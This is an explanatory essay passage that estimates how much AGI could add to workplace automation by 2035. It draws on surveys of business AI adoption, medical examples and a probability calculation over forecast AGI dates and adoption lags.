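A doctor's notes are also text, and AI is already good at writing them from a recording or dictation. But other doctors rely on them to treat the patient, insurers use them to decide what to pay, and a court may read them after a mistake. According to *AI as Normal Technology*, malpractice liability, professional codes and the regulation of medical devices discourage doctors from handing over their judgment to AI.

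Surveys give very different pictures of how doctors use AI. A survey by the American Medical Association found that a majority used it, but this included transcribing dictated notes. About 12% used a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The AI Futures Project cites a study from about the same time in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. The questions and probably the samples differed, and the 76% could include a doctor who once asked ChatGPT about a drug. Neither result shows that AI made decisions in place of doctors.

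Radiology shows that employers can use AI widely without cutting staff. The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, uses more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. But Prospect reports that the clinic employs 55% more radiologists than it did when Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training them. Demand for scans may have grown, so without AI the clinic might have hired even more radiologists.

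AGI would write more accurate notes, but a doctor would still have to read and sign them for as long as the law or the hospital required it. If a note takes ten minutes to write and two to check, AI can take over up to 80% of the work even if a doctor signs every note. The hospital could reach that point with AI short of AGI. AGI could help automate the remaining 20% only by building up a safety record good enough for lawmakers or the hospital to drop the requirement.

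In both cases, AGI might add little by 2035, though for opposite reasons. It could add more in work such as animation, which AI still does badly and few rules protect from automation.

### How many businesses use AI now

The U.S. Census Bureau surveys businesses about AI every two weeks. Until November 2025, it asked whether they used AI to produce goods or services. It then asked about use in any business function, which immediately raised reported use by 159% in manufacturing and 47% in professional services. Figures from before and after the change are therefore not comparable.

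*Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026), a note for the Federal Reserve, puts the share at about 18% at the end of 2025. It stayed between 17% and 20% until early May 2026, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). TechInformed (2026) reports just over 21% for the second quarter, citing a Bureau of Economic Analysis paper. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports a rise from 18% to 22% in eight months on the new question.

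These figures give a sole trader the same weight as a company with 100,000 employees, and large companies use AI more. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that weighting businesses by number of employees raises the share from 18% to 32%. Surveys of executives and workers give different results.

| Measure | Date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses that use AI | November 2025–January 2026 | 18% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
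| The same, weighted by employees | November 2025–January 2026 | 32% | *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* |
| Workforce at businesses that use AI, according to executives | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| Workers who use generative AI at work | November 2025 | 41% | Allen |
| Workers who use it at work every day | November 2025 | 12% | Allen |

Most of the gap between 18% and 78% must have causes other than the size of the businesses in each survey. Allen attributes much of the gap to size, but weighting the Census Bureau's own answers by employees closes only 14 of the 60 percentage points. The rest may arise because executives count small experiments that other respondents ignore, or feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

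McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40% of companies with yearly revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of companies reporting any effect on earnings from AI was 37%, no higher than a year earlier. Wider use with little visible effect on earnings so far fits the early part of a J-curve, but it would also fit a technology that businesses were buying without much benefit.

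If the share of businesses using AI keeps rising by four percentage points every eight months, it will reach nearly 80% by the end of 2035. If the odds of use instead keep growing at their recent rate, it will reach about 90%. Both extrapolations use only eight months of data, and a business that uses AI once a fortnight counts the same as one that has automated half its work. But the extrapolations suggest that most businesses will have some experience with AI by 2035, whether or not AGI arrives.

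### A calculation for 2035

How much time AGI has to change anything by 2035 depends on when it arrives and how long adoption takes. Alexander has estimated both. He defines AGI as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and the lag as the time from then until AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the lag is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. He attributes most of the longer lags he considers possible to regulation, though he notes that it delayed even the robotaxi company Waymo by only about five years.

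His dates for AGI are 25% by 2027 and 50% by 2034. The calculation below treats the first 25% as arriving in 2027 and spreads the next 25% evenly over 2028 to 2034, which comes to about 3.6% a year. It also assumes that the chance of a short enough lag rises in a straight line between his figures. If p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year t and L(s) is the chance that the lag is no longer than s years, the chance that AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by 2035 is

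P = Σ p(t) × L(2035 − t).

| AGI arrives in | Chance of arrival | Chance that the lag is short enough | Contribution to P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 25% | 43% | 10.7 points |
| 2028–2030 | 10.7% | 39% falling to 32% | 3.8 points |
| 2031–2034 | 14.3% | 29% falling to 8% | 2.8 points |
| 2035 | 2.3% | 0% | 0 points |
| Any year to 2035 | 52% | – | 17% |

The 17% is an illustration, because Alexander gave only a few round numbers and did not do this calculation himself. More than three-fifths of it comes from the possibility that AGI arrives in 2027. If that year ends without AGI and nothing else changes, the figure falls to about 9%.

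The calculation also treats the dates and the lag as independent, which they may not be. If fast progress brings AGI early, it may soon produce still better AI that is good at overcoming obstacles to its own adoption. Alexander's median for AI smarter than the top human experts in most fields is only four years after AGI, well before his median for adoption. Early AGI could instead alarm governments into strict regulation. The 17% would rise to 34% if the earliest arrivals always had the shortest lags, and fall to zero if they always had the longest.

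#### Changing the inputs

The table below changes one input at a time. Halving the wait for AGI, counted from the end of 2026, moves Alexander's 50% date from 2034 to 2030. Halving the lag gives a 25% chance that it is under a year and a half and a 50% chance that it is under five years. Alexander's figures don't determine how the other 50% is spread across longer lags, so the result is a range. The last row uses the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose answers imply about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Spreading that chance evenly over 2027 to 2039 gives 14% by 2035, which is probably too high.

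| Assumptions | AI does half of knowledge-work jobs by 2035 | The same, if AGI arrives by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander's dates and lag | 17% | 33% |
| Wait for AGI halved | 23% | 32% |
| Adoption lag halved | 22–28% | 43–54% |
| The panel's dates, Alexander's lag | 4% | 25% |

Halving the wait for AGI raises the overall chance about as much as halving the adoption lag. But AGI dates account for more of the disagreement between forecasters than the lag does, because replacing Alexander's dates with the panel's cuts the overall chance by about four-fifths.

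But the claim about generative AI begins with "if AGI arrives before 2035", so the right-hand column fits it better. There the lag matters much more. Halving the wait for AGI hardly changes the result, because it adds both earlier arrivals and arrivals in the early 2030s, which leave little time for adoption. Halving the lag raises the result by at least ten points. Studying how quickly businesses hand over work would therefore test the claim better than another survey about when AGI will arrive.

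#### A lower bar

The claim requires much less than automating half of all knowledge-work jobs. AGI only has to add something to the automation that would have happened anyway. The illustration in the first section assumed that AGI adds nothing during the adoption lag and then adds 10 percentage points a year. With a three-year lag, AGI would make some difference by 2035 if it arrived by 2031. Alexander's dates imply a 39% chance of that, or about 75% if AGI arrives by 2035. With a six-year lag, only an arrival in 2027 or 2028 would make a difference, and the chances fall to 29% and 55%.

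As the adoption lag grows, the expected size of AGI's effect falls faster than the probability of an effect. With Alexander's dates and the first section's baseline of 40%, AGI adds an average of 16 percentage points by 2035 if the lag is three years, and 5 if it is six. These averages include the futures in which AGI arrives too late to add anything.

Assuming a fixed lag is also too strict, since some shops would start using AGI for product descriptions in its first month. Almost any arrival before 2035 would therefore add a little automation somewhere, but an arrival in 2034 might add so little that no survey could detect it.
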